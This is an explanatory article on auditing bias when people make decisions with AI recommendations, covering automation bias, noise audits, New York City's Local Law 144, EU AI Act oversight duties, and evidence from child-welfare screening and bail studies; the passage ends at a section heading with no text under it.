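# Bias audits for decisions that people make with AI recommendations

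## People, recommendations and the biases each brings

A bias audit checks for errors that lean in one direction, such as a tendency to turn down qualified applicants from one group. When software decides alone, the auditor has only the software to examine. But in hospitals, banks, courts, armed forces and hiring, the software often produces a recommendation, and a person considers it and decides. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, the reviewer is the person who makes the final decision, and a pair is a reviewer and a machine working on the same case. How well the pair decides depends on the machine's accuracy, the reviewer's existing biases, and how the recommendation changes the reviewer's judgement, so even an accurate machine can make the final decisions worse.

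A claims officer at a health insurer, for example, must decide whether to pay for a spinal injection. The evidence in the file is a diagnosis, a scan and a list of treatments the patient has already tried. Software compares the file with past claims and estimates a 70% chance that the claim fails the coverage rules. The insurer has set the software to recommend rejection above 60%, so the word "reject" appears beside the file. The officer sees this recommendation, but not the 70% estimate or the 60% cut-off. She reads the file, closely or not, weighs the recommendation against what she finds, and signs the decision.

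Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people who are 65 and older or have disabilities, has run a pilot called WISeR in six states since January 2026. Technology companies in the pilot check requests for a short list of procedures. According to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a human clinician must review every refusal, but CMS wants approvals to be automatic wherever possible. The clinician can therefore stop wrong refusals but doesn't see wrong approvals that were made automatically.

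### Errors and thresholds

The officer decides whether to reject a claim, so a "positive" is a rejection. A false positive is a rejected claim that the insurer should have paid, and a false negative is a paid claim that it should have rejected. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, so it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

Suppose 1,000 claims come in and 100 of them deserve rejection. Two officers are equally good at telling sound claims from unsound ones. Anna rejects on modest suspicion, so she catches 80 of the 100 but wrongly rejects 90 of the other 900, for an accuracy of 89%. Ben requires strong evidence, so he catches only 50 but wrongly rejects just 15, for an accuracy of 93.5%. Approving every claim unread would be 90% accurate, which is better than Anna's score. Anna and Ben differ in their threshold, the amount of evidence a decider requires before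 saying yes (here, yes to rejection). Which of them the insurer should prefer depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which accuracy doesn't measure.

Counting decisions also doesn't show whether they were right. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes research that found use of the procedures under WISeR fell by about 20% in the pilot states compared with other states. The researchers could not tell whether the procedures that weren't performed were wasteful or legitimate.

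### What the reviewer brings

A prior bias is a systematic lean that the reviewer has before seeing any recommendation. It can concern the cases, the threshold or machines.

People are biased about the cases when they favour some over others on grounds that should not count. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) measured one such bias in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*. They showed online workers eight short professional biographies, for example four of attorneys and four of paralegals, with men and women equally represented, and asked them to pick the four attorneys. Their measure of bias is the share of female attorneys that people correctly picked, minus the same share for male attorneys. If people pick 65% of the female attorneys and 55% of the male attorneys, the bias is 10 percentage points towards women.

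Ben's habit of approving doubtful claims, whoever files them, is a bias in his threshold if he has no good reason for it. Because he is equally lenient with everyone, a test that only compares groups could miss this bias.

People can rely on a machine's recommendations too much or too little. Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available evidence should have led to a different decision. Algorithm aversion means discounting the output more than its record warrants. For example, an officer shows algorithm aversion by ignoring software that is right nine times in ten after watching it make two silly mistakes.

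Following an AI recommendation counts as automation bias only if there was evidence against the recommendation, according to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). If an officer wrongly accepts a "reject" recommendation but the file contained no such evidence, the error is not automation bias. The paper distinguishes a weak form, in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which she sees it and defers anyway. More time to read the file would help with the weak form but might do little for the strong one.

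### Where the terms came from

The concern predates modern AI and began in aviation. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist gave pilots a wrong instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of pilots made this mistake with the automated checklist, compared with one quarter using a traditional one. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later gave pilots airline-style flight scenarios and defined automation bias as the errors that follow when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". These include omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid gave no warning, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction.

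*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment from that decade that anticipated most of the later debate. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map on a simulated flight, and half of them had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed doing. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. Over 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it, and followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The reported averages imply that students with the aid got about 11 more responses right than the other students on the 88 events it handled properly, and about 6 fewer on the other 12.

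On average, these students guessed that the machine's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. So a reviewer can underestimate a system's accuracy and still follow its wrong instructions, and a questionnaire about trust may not detect this problem.

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later in clinical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians using a computerised diagnostic system abandoned their own correct decision for the system's wrong one in 6% of cases. Changing from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the recommendation is a harmful switch, and the reverse is a helpful switch. Any fair account of a system has to count both.

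People can also rely too little on automation. Parasuraman and Riley wrote in 1997 of the "disuse" of automation that outperforms manual work. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) for the newer term, "algorithm aversion", which describes people avoiding or overriding an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it demonstrably beats human judgement.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

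### Bias and noise

Noise is unwanted scatter in judgements of the same case. It is a different fault from bias, and usually calls for a different cure.

Suppose the right payment on a damaged roof is £1,000. Three officers in one branch, working separately, value the damage at £1,190, £1,200 and £1,210. Three in another branch value it at £700, £1,000 and £1,300. The first branch has a bias of £200 and almost no scatter. The second has no bias, since its average is exactly right, but a customer's payment depends heavily on which officer handles the claim. Statisticians combine the two faults by averaging the squared errors, which equals the bias squared plus the variance (the average squared distance from the group's own mean). The result is 200² + 67, or about 40,000, for the first branch and 0 + 60,000 for the second, so the unbiased branch is worse by this measure.

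An ordinary error rate combines noise and bias. A deployer needs several people to judge the same file to measure noise, and needs to know the right answer to measure bias. If everyone follows the AI's recommendations, their judgments will vary less, but any bias in the recommendations will affect the decision on every file.

### What the machine brings

The AI also has something like a prior bias, its machine prior, which is the set of base rates and associations it learned in training. A base rate is how common something is before the particular case is considered, and people are poor at using it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of breast screening. About 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test catches 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women screened, it flags 8 of the 10 who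 have cancer and 99 of the 990 who don't. Only 8 of the 107 flagged women, about 7%, have cancer, but many people, including physicians, put a flagged woman's chance of having it at 80%.

Now move the same test to a clinic where 30% of the women have cancer. It flags 240 who do and 70 who do not, so a flag means a 77% chance. The strength of the evidence is the same in both places. A flag is eight times as likely in a woman with cancer as in a woman without (80% against 10%), and the rule is

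odds after the test = odds before the test × 8.

The first term on the right has changed. A raw test result is evidence that the doctor still has to combine with a base rate. A statement such as "7% chance of cancer", or the word "reject", is a conclusion that already includes a base rate from wherever the training data came from. If the officer then marks the claim down again because "claims like this are usually bad", she may be counting the same fact twice.

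von Felten and colleagues built a machine with a bad prior on purpose. They trained one model to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart on equal numbers of each, and another on 95,979 dengue cases against 10,862 cases of the other two combined, roughly what a developer might collect during an outbreak. On a common test set the lopsided model was right 73.2% of the time and the balanced one 81.9%. On its own training data the lopsided model scored 95.0%. A deployer who checked it on cases from the outbreak would have found little wrong with it. Nor did the damage stay in the machine: over repeated use, people working with the lopsided model chose dengue more often even before they saw its advice.

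Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. An officer who would have put the chance that a claim is bad at 30%, but reads "80%" before opening the file, may settle on 55%. This can happen whatever she thinks of machines, since a colleague's note could have the same effect. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Software is well calibrated if about seven in ten of the claims it scores at 70% turn out to be bad, and the same test applies to the officer's own hunches.

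### Two yardsticks

Whether a person and an AI work well together depends on what the pair is compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two comparisons. A pair shows human augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and human-AI synergy if it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the task was to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the machine alone 73%, and the pair 69%. The pair was 14 points more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the machine, a difference of 40 extra mistakes in every 1,000 reviews. A deployer who had compared the pair only with people alone would have reported a success. When the same experimenters used pictures of birds, the machine again scored 73%, but people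 alone scored 81% and the pair 90%, so the pair did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize, plausibly, that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

The hotel pattern, in which people do better with recommendations than alone but worse than the machine, is common. Peng and colleagues found it for attorneys, where people correctly picked 60% of them, a neural network 79%, and people with the network's recommendations 66%. On the stricter test, against the aid alone, Skitka's students came out about level. They got 88.67 events right, and obeying the aid every time would have got 88. Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI scored on average 0.64 standard deviations above people alone and 0.23 below the better of person and machine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in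 *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found 0.53 above and 0.35 below, although the second figure rests on only 171 of their 1,955 measurements because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself.

Comparing reviewers who see recommendations with reviewers who don't is the weaker test, but it is still useful where law or ethics rules out leaving a decision to software. The deployer can then choose only whether to give reviewers recommendations. Even there, the stricter comparison with the software alone shows how much accuracy is lost between the recommendation and the final decision.

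People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what a deployer should study before it introduces a system. Some think it should test the machine for accuracy and for differences between groups, as legal bias audits do, and keep a human reviewer to catch what the test missed. Others would begin with a baseline study, which measures how reviewers decide before they see any recommendations, because otherwise nobody can tell which biases were already present. Still others insist on a joint test, which compares the person alone, the machine alone and the pair on comparable cases, because the pair's results cannot be worked out from separate scores for the person and the machine.

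## The view that testing the machine and keeping a human reviewer is enough

People who hold this view start with the machine because it is the new element. Recruiters, claims officers and judges made decisions, good and bad, long before they had software recommendations. If the machine does badly in testing, the deployer can fix or reject it before it affects any decision.

A machine's errors can also affect more people than a person's. A recruiter who undervalues applicants from one university does so only in the files she reviews, and a colleague may have the opposite bias. A tool with the same bias as the recruiter applies it to every applicant, and the next employer an applicant tries may use the same tool.

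Testing a machine is also quick and easy. An auditor can run 10,000 old applications through it overnight, swap the men's and women's names, and run them again. Any change in the scores must come from the names. This is much harder to do with recruiters, who get tired, remember files they have seen and may behave better when they know someone is watching. Fixing a machine is simpler too, because a developer can retrain the model or move its threshold once, and the change applies to every later decision.

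The reviewer may have information that the machine lacks. A claims officer, for example, can phone the surgeon. Her name is also on the decision, so the patient knows whom to challenge.

A human reviewer can improve the results without being more accurate than the machine. Suppose the machine is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. The reviewer corrects 60 of those errors but also mistakenly overrules the machine in 2% of the 900 cases it got right, which adds 18 errors. The total falls from 100 errors to 58. But if a better machine is wrong in only 20 cases, a reviewer with the same rates corrects 12 errors and adds about 20, so the total rises from 20 to about 28. Whether the reviewer helps depends on how many errors she corrects and how many she adds, and testing the machine alone doesn't measure either number.

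### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires the machine-testing half of this view. Employers may use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess job applicants or employees seeking promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

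The audit's main measure is the impact ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines it as the selection rate for one category of people divided by the rate for the most selected category. If 200 women and 200 men apply, and 60 women and 80 men go forward, the selection rates are 30% and 40%. The impact ratio for women is

0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

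The auditor makes the same calculation for racial and ethnic categories, and for combinations such as Asian women.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor finds the median score for the whole sample and compares the share of each category that scored above it. This can miss a bias among the highest scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% and 4% and the ratio is 0.25.

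An impact ratio also doesn't measure accuracy. An employer who chose applicants by lottery would get a ratio close to 1.00 in a large sample, but would hire many unsuitable people. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses the term "disparate impact audit" instead of the law's "bias audit" because the calculation covers only one type of bias and only race and gender.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is evidence of adverse impact, so 0.75 would fall short. New York City modelled its calculation on those guidelines but didn't adopt the cut-off. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law doesn't require employers to act on an audit's findings. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

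An employer that tests the machine and keeps a human reviewer might still break another law. In December 2025 New York's governor signed an amendment that expressly recognises discrimination claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes the risk to an employer whose own data show such an effect.

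Small samples make the ratios harder to interpret. In the city's final rule, a worked example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33, based on 12 women, three of whom scored above the median. If two more had scored above it, the ratio would have been about 0.56. The department has set no specific requirement for statistical significance.

Reviewers' decisions don't enter the calculation if the auditor uses scores. They may if the auditor uses selection rates, because the rule allows the auditor to count either the applicants the tool classified or the applicants who moved forward after the employer used it. Suppose a tool recommends 40% of men and 40% of women. Recruiters interview 90% of the recommended men, 60% of the recommended women and nobody else, so 36% of all the men and 24% of all the women get interviews. The ratio of the women's rate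 to the men's is 1.00 if the auditor counts recommendations and 0.67 if the auditor counts interviews. The auditor can't tell from the 0.67 alone whether the tool or the recruiters caused the gap.

Many employers who keep people in charge of decisions don't need an audit. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Fisher Phillips, a US law firm, calls this a loophole because employers can properly say they are not covered as long as human managers play the predominant role. But a recruiter who believes she gives a score little weight may be wrong, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure how much the score influences her.

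Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every audit made public by early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest US companies by revenue.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls about these tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible department.

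The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all the potential violations. Their firm sells bias audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement. The department has since gained a new commissioner and a larger budget, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities.

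Poor enforcement makes the small number of complaints so far weak evidence that the tools are fair, but it doesn't refute the case for testing machines.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers the reviewer in more detail. Its strictest rules, short of a ban, apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, credit scoring and some public services, as well as safety components in certain regulated products. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

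Article 14(4)(b) also requires the provider to enable these people to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. The Act's definition is broader than the one Jovchevski and colleagues use, because it doesn't require the reviewer to have had evidence against the output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act names no other psychological bias. It doesn't mention algorithm aversion, or the biases about cases and thresholds that a reviewer may already have.

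Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the system makes or assists decisions about people in areas such as hiring or credit, the deployer must tell those people that it is using the system.

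These duties were originally due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit on August 2, 2026. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 moved that date to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act requires the provider to make reviewers aware of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier observe that the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload, training and working conditions. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop an insurer from giving each officer 80 files a day. They argue that the deployer should share the duty wherever it controls the causes, although Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention automation bias.

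Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider needs to do more than give a warning, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and nobody can know whether a warning is effective without checking. On their reading, the Act would require some evidence about how reviewers behave. A warning could also lead reviewers to reject good recommendations, and those errors could harm applicants or patients.

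Proving that automation bias affected a decision would be difficult. One wrong decision is rarely enough, since a reviewer might have made the same mistake without the machine. An experiment could help, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect that recreating the conditions after a dispute would usually cost too much. They think courts will depend on expert witnesses, who might examine records of how long reviewers spent on each case. An officer who approved the rejection of a 40-page claim in nine seconds probably didn't read it.

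People may also disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider treats an interview rate for women below 80% of the rate for men as a sign of unfairness. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The ratio is 75%, so the system fails the provider's test, but one more interview for a woman would raise it to 100%. Even if every applicant had the same 35% chance of an interview, the numbers of women and men interviewed would differ about four times in five. The reviewer might reasonably decide that the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind her to the provider's 80% figure.

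### Child-welfare screeners who saw wrong scores

Some of the best evidence that reviewers catch errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. People call to report suspected abuse or neglect, and a screener decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to estimate a child's risk and gives the screener a score from 1 to 20. The default for the highest scores is to investigate, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to do otherwise.

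In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) made use of a technical fault in which the software miscalculated some of its inputs and displayed some scores that were too high or too low. The researchers worked out the correct scores and compared both versions with the screeners' decisions.

The researchers first established that the tool had influenced the screeners, whose decisions changed after the county introduced it. They then found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. If screeners had just obeyed the tool, they would have treated two reports with the same displayed score alike, even if the correct scores differed.

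This is strong evidence because the screeners were trained staff making real decisions. But they had also heard the allegation and could look at the family's history. If the software miscounted a family's previous reports, a screener could notice that the score didn't fit the records. A bias that the tool had learned from past decisions would be harder to notice, because the file might contain nothing that contradicts it. The "correct" score was also just the score the tool would have produced from correct inputs, and it could still have been a poor estimate of the danger to the child.

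For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of decisions at the same hotline and interviewed screeners. If the county had followed the tool alone, the share of reports selected for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With screeners making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. The screeners said they considered each family's situation as a whole and adjusted for what the tool left out, such as the details of the allegation.

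The screeners removed more than half of the gap that the tool would have produced alone. That comparison doesn't show whether the gap was smaller than it would have been if the screeners had worked without the tool. A smaller gap also doesn't mean that more decisions were right, and the results for accuracy were less clear.

Expecting the same from every reviewer would be risky. The screeners had their own information and were allowed to disagree with the tool, while a recruiter may see little more than a CV and a score. In experiments by the European Commission with HR and banking staff, and by the University of Washington on hiring, people often followed biased recommendations.

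### Ben Green's objection, and the reply

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that oversight rules assume people can recognise when the machine is wrong, an ability they have not been shown to have. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. All of them depend on this ability, whether they restrict decisions made solely by a machine, emphasise the reviewer's freedom to overrule it, or require the reviewer's involvement to be "meaningful".

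Green reviews evidence that people often can't reliably judge a machine's recommendations. They accept bad ones and reject good ones. For example, students in Skitka's study followed about two thirds of an automated aid's wrong instructions, even though they had accurate gauges in front of them.

He also argues that a weak safeguard can be worse than none. An agency might hesitate to buy a tool with known faults if the tool would decide alone. With a reviewer in place, the agency can buy it and assume that she will catch the errors. When she misses one, the agency and the vendor can blame her. Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who, like this reviewer, takes the blame for a system she had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

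Green would make the agency justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan.

The child-welfare studies count against the strongest version of Green's objection, because the screeners did recognise some of the machine's errors. But the studies don't show that another deployer's reviewers would do the same, so Green's demand for evidence about the particular form of oversight still applies.

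Defenders of human review reply that catching errors is only part of the reviewer's job. If an insurer's software rejects a claim and nobody has the authority to reconsider it, a patient who resubmits the same file will get the same answer. A human reviewer can listen to an explanation, accept a document that the form had no place for, and be questioned later about her reasons. Anyone who proposes removing the reviewer has to find another way to provide all of this.

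Legislators continue to value human involvement for these reasons. EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in certain decisions made solely by machines, and a right to contest them. California's No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect in July 2027, requires human involvement in dismissals and disciplinary action. National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use* reports that employers who rely primarily on an automated system for these decisions must also give the worker a human contact. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have shown a similar preference in the EU AI Act, accepting some human error to prevent power from shifting to machines.

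This reply is persuasive about appeals, but an appeal doesn't require a person to review every case beforehand. An insurer could let software make the first decision and have an officer hear every challenge. However, people who don't know they have been wronged, or who are too ill to argue, may never appeal. Reviewing every case could protect them only if the officer has the time, information and authority to change the result.

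Similarly, it is fair to hold an officer responsible for a decision if she had a real chance to make a different one. If her employer gives her nine seconds per file and penalises her for disagreeing with the software, her signature identifies someone to blame but does not improve the decision.

A deployer has good reasons to keep a human reviewer to handle appeals and take responsibility for decisions. If it also relies on the reviewer to catch errors, it needs to know how often she catches them. Researchers could study this in Allegheny County because the software happened to display wrong scores and they could later work out the correct ones. Most deployers would have to test it deliberately, by giving reviewers cases with known answers and making some of the recommendations wrong.

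## The view that people's own judgement should be measured first

People who hold this view think that human judgement often causes more errors than the software does, and that the human errors are harder to see. They also point out that without a baseline study of people's unaided decisions, nobody can say what the software changed.

An insurer might find, a year after introducing software, that its officers reject 15% of claims from rural patients and 10% of equally sound claims from everyone else. These figures alone don't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk since the software was introduced. If the officers used to reject 20% of the rural claims and 10% of the others, the gap has halved. If they used to reject 10% of both, the gap is new and the software may have caused it.

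### People compared with formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the case against unaided judgement in 1954. He compared two ways of turning facts about a person, such as test scores and a case history, into a prediction. A clinician can form an impression from the facts, or a formula can combine them by fixed rules. In all but one of the roughly 20 studies Meehl found, the formula was at least as accurate as the clinician. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), he also had to argue, against many objections, that the question of which method predicts better was a real one.

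Grove and Meehl later reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that formulas almost always did as well as people or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Formulas did substantially better in fewer than half of the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis).

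Formulas predict well partly because they give the same answer every time they are given the same facts. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that even formulas with random weights predicted well, as long as each fact counted in the right direction. If formulas that crude can compete with experts, inconsistency probably makes the experts much less accurate.

In some studies the clinicians also had information that the formula lacked, such as an interview, and reviewers of that research still found no advantage for them. This counts against the argument that a reviewer helps because she has information that the software lacks. But people may be good at collecting information and bad at combining it. An officer who phones the surgeon could enter the surgeon's answer in the file and let the software weigh it. The screeners in Allegheny County used their extra information to notice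 when a score was wrong, which is a different task from making the whole prediction.

### The insurance noise audit

In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that organisations underestimate how much their own experts disagree. Kahneman says in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* that insurers already look for bias against particular groups but tend to overlook inconsistency. His explanation, reported in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, is that this inconsistency, or noise, shows up only in statistics. For example, a customer who gets a high quote never learns what another underwriter at the same insurer would have charged.

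In 2015 Kahneman tested this at a large insurance company, where 48 underwriters, the staff who set policy prices, priced the same realistic cases. Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) quotes his description of the measure. He took two underwriters at random and divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. For example, premiums of £800 and £1,400 differ by £600 and average £1,100, which gives about 55%.

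The company's executives had predicted a difference of about 10%. The actual median was 55% for underwriters and 43% for the claims adjusters who decide how much to pay out, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). When Kahneman and his coauthors asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected among experts, the median answer was also 10%. One senior executive at the insurer estimated that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but the audit didn't require an estimate of the right premium to show that the underwriters disagreed.

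Criminal sentencing suggests how much a recommendation can reduce noise. According to strategy+business, differences between US judges fell after a 1984 law led to mandatory sentencing ranges. In 2005 the Supreme Court turned the ranges into recommendations, and the differences doubled.

### The New York bail study

Economists and computer scientists have also compared judges with software. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) examines how judges decide, after an arrest, whether to release a defendant until trial. At the time of the study, state law allowed judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. Rambachan and Ludwig describe this kind of prediction as very hard for anyone, even experienced judges.

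Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained software on cases from 2008 to 2013. The software used facts that the judges had at the hearing, such as the current charge and the defendant's criminal record, but not race, ethnicity or gender. The researchers then simulated releasing defendants according to the software's risk estimates. At the judges' own jailing rate, crime (mainly failing to appear in court) would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The results also held for other outcomes, such as re-arrest, and the software could make these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

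These figures show how serious the judges' prediction errors may have been, which no audit of software could have revealed. They don't show how judges would respond to the software's advice, because no judge in the simulation received it. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports a later estimate by Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics.

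### Testing for noise with shared and repeated files

A deployer can run its own noise audit in a few weeks. It chooses perhaps 20 files that represent ordinary work and has a dozen or more reviewers each judge all of them separately. A month later, the reviewers judge some of the files again, with the names and dates changed so that they are unlikely to recognise them.

The results separate three kinds of noise that Kahneman and his coauthors name. Level noise is the difference between reviewers' averages, as when one officer values every roof higher than her colleagues do. Pattern noise comes from reviewers' different reactions to particular cases, as when one officer is generous about storm damage and strict about leaks. Occasion noise is the difference between the same person's judgements of the same file at different times.

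If these sources are independent, their variances add up. Say that officers' valuations of the same roof have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of £100. Their personal averages across all the files have a standard deviation of £60, and repeated valuations by the same officer have one of £48. The pattern noise is then

√(100² − 60² − 48²) = £64.

Officers whose average valuations differ may need a shared scale with worked examples. Averaging two officers' separate valuations would halve the total variance, whatever its source.

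The deployer doesn't need to know the right answers, but the audit can't detect a bias that every officer shares. Reviewers may also read more carefully than usual during a test.

Lin, Jung and colleagues found that test conditions can change the result of a baseline. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), they asked laypeople to predict whether defendants would reoffend. People did about as well as algorithms under conditions like those of an earlier study, in which they learned after each answer whether it was right. Without this feedback, they did much worse than the algorithms. Judges don't find out right away whether a defendant will reoffend, so a baseline study that gave them immediate feedback would make them look better than they are.

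### Testing for group bias with matched files

Matched files show whether reviewers treat one group differently. The deployer makes two copies of an application that differ in one attribute, such as whether the first name is a man's or a woman's, and randomly decides which recruiters see which copy. Each recruiter gets a mixture of men's and women's names but never sees both copies of one application, since that would reveal the test.

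If recruiters offer interviews in 42% of 1,000 judgements with a man's name and 36% of 1,000 with a woman's, the gap is 6 percentage points. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but it often would with only 50 judgements per group. The deployer may not know what the name meant to the recruiters, since a name can also suggest age or social class. The test detects only biases that someone thought to look for, and it can miss biases that cancel out. If half the recruiters favour men by 10 points and half favour women by 10 points, the average gap is zero, although every applicant's chances depend on who reads the file.

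### Finding out which cues people use

Regression estimates how much weight reviewers give to each feature of a case. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, used it with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between applicants for a job or a loan in 12 pairs, and 460 of them did so without AI. The researchers recorded how the two applicants in each pair differed and fitted an equation of roughly this form:

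chance of choosing A = 50% + (gender weight × gender difference) + (nationality weight × nationality difference) + …

The other terms covered education, age, income and an interview score. A gender weight of 6 points, for example, would mean that people chose a woman over an otherwise identical man 56% of the time. Without AI, the professionals favoured women, Germans, younger people, and applicants with more education, higher incomes or better interview scores.

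A deployer can run the same analysis on its old decisions and examine many features at once. But the weights can mislead if the data leave out something that reviewers saw. For example, if a clinic often forgets to attach scans, officers will reject more of its claims, and a regression that doesn't account for the missing scans will make this look like prejudice against the clinic. The deployer also can't use the regression to determine whether income is a fair reason to prefer someone.

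The simplest way to learn what people favour is to ask them. Gaudeul and colleagues had the professionals rate the importance of each characteristic and name the type of applicant they preferred. Those who stated a preference for a type tended to choose it more often. But 51% said they preferred men, while the choices of the group without AI leaned towards women. Someone who relied only on stated preferences could have predicted the wrong direction. People may not know their own preferences, or may not want to admit them.

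An implicit association test looks for associations that people don't report. People taking it use two keys to sort words and pictures as quickly as possible. In one round, men and career words share a key, and in another, women and career words do. Someone who is consistently faster when men and career words share a key probably associates the two more readily. The usual score is the difference between the person's average times in the two rounds, divided by the spread of their times, so a difference of 150 milliseconds and a spread of 300 milliseconds give a score of 0.5. Scores often change when the same person takes the test again, and they only weakly predict what individuals do, so a low score doesn't mean that a recruiter treats applicants fairly.

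### Testing calibration with confidence ratings

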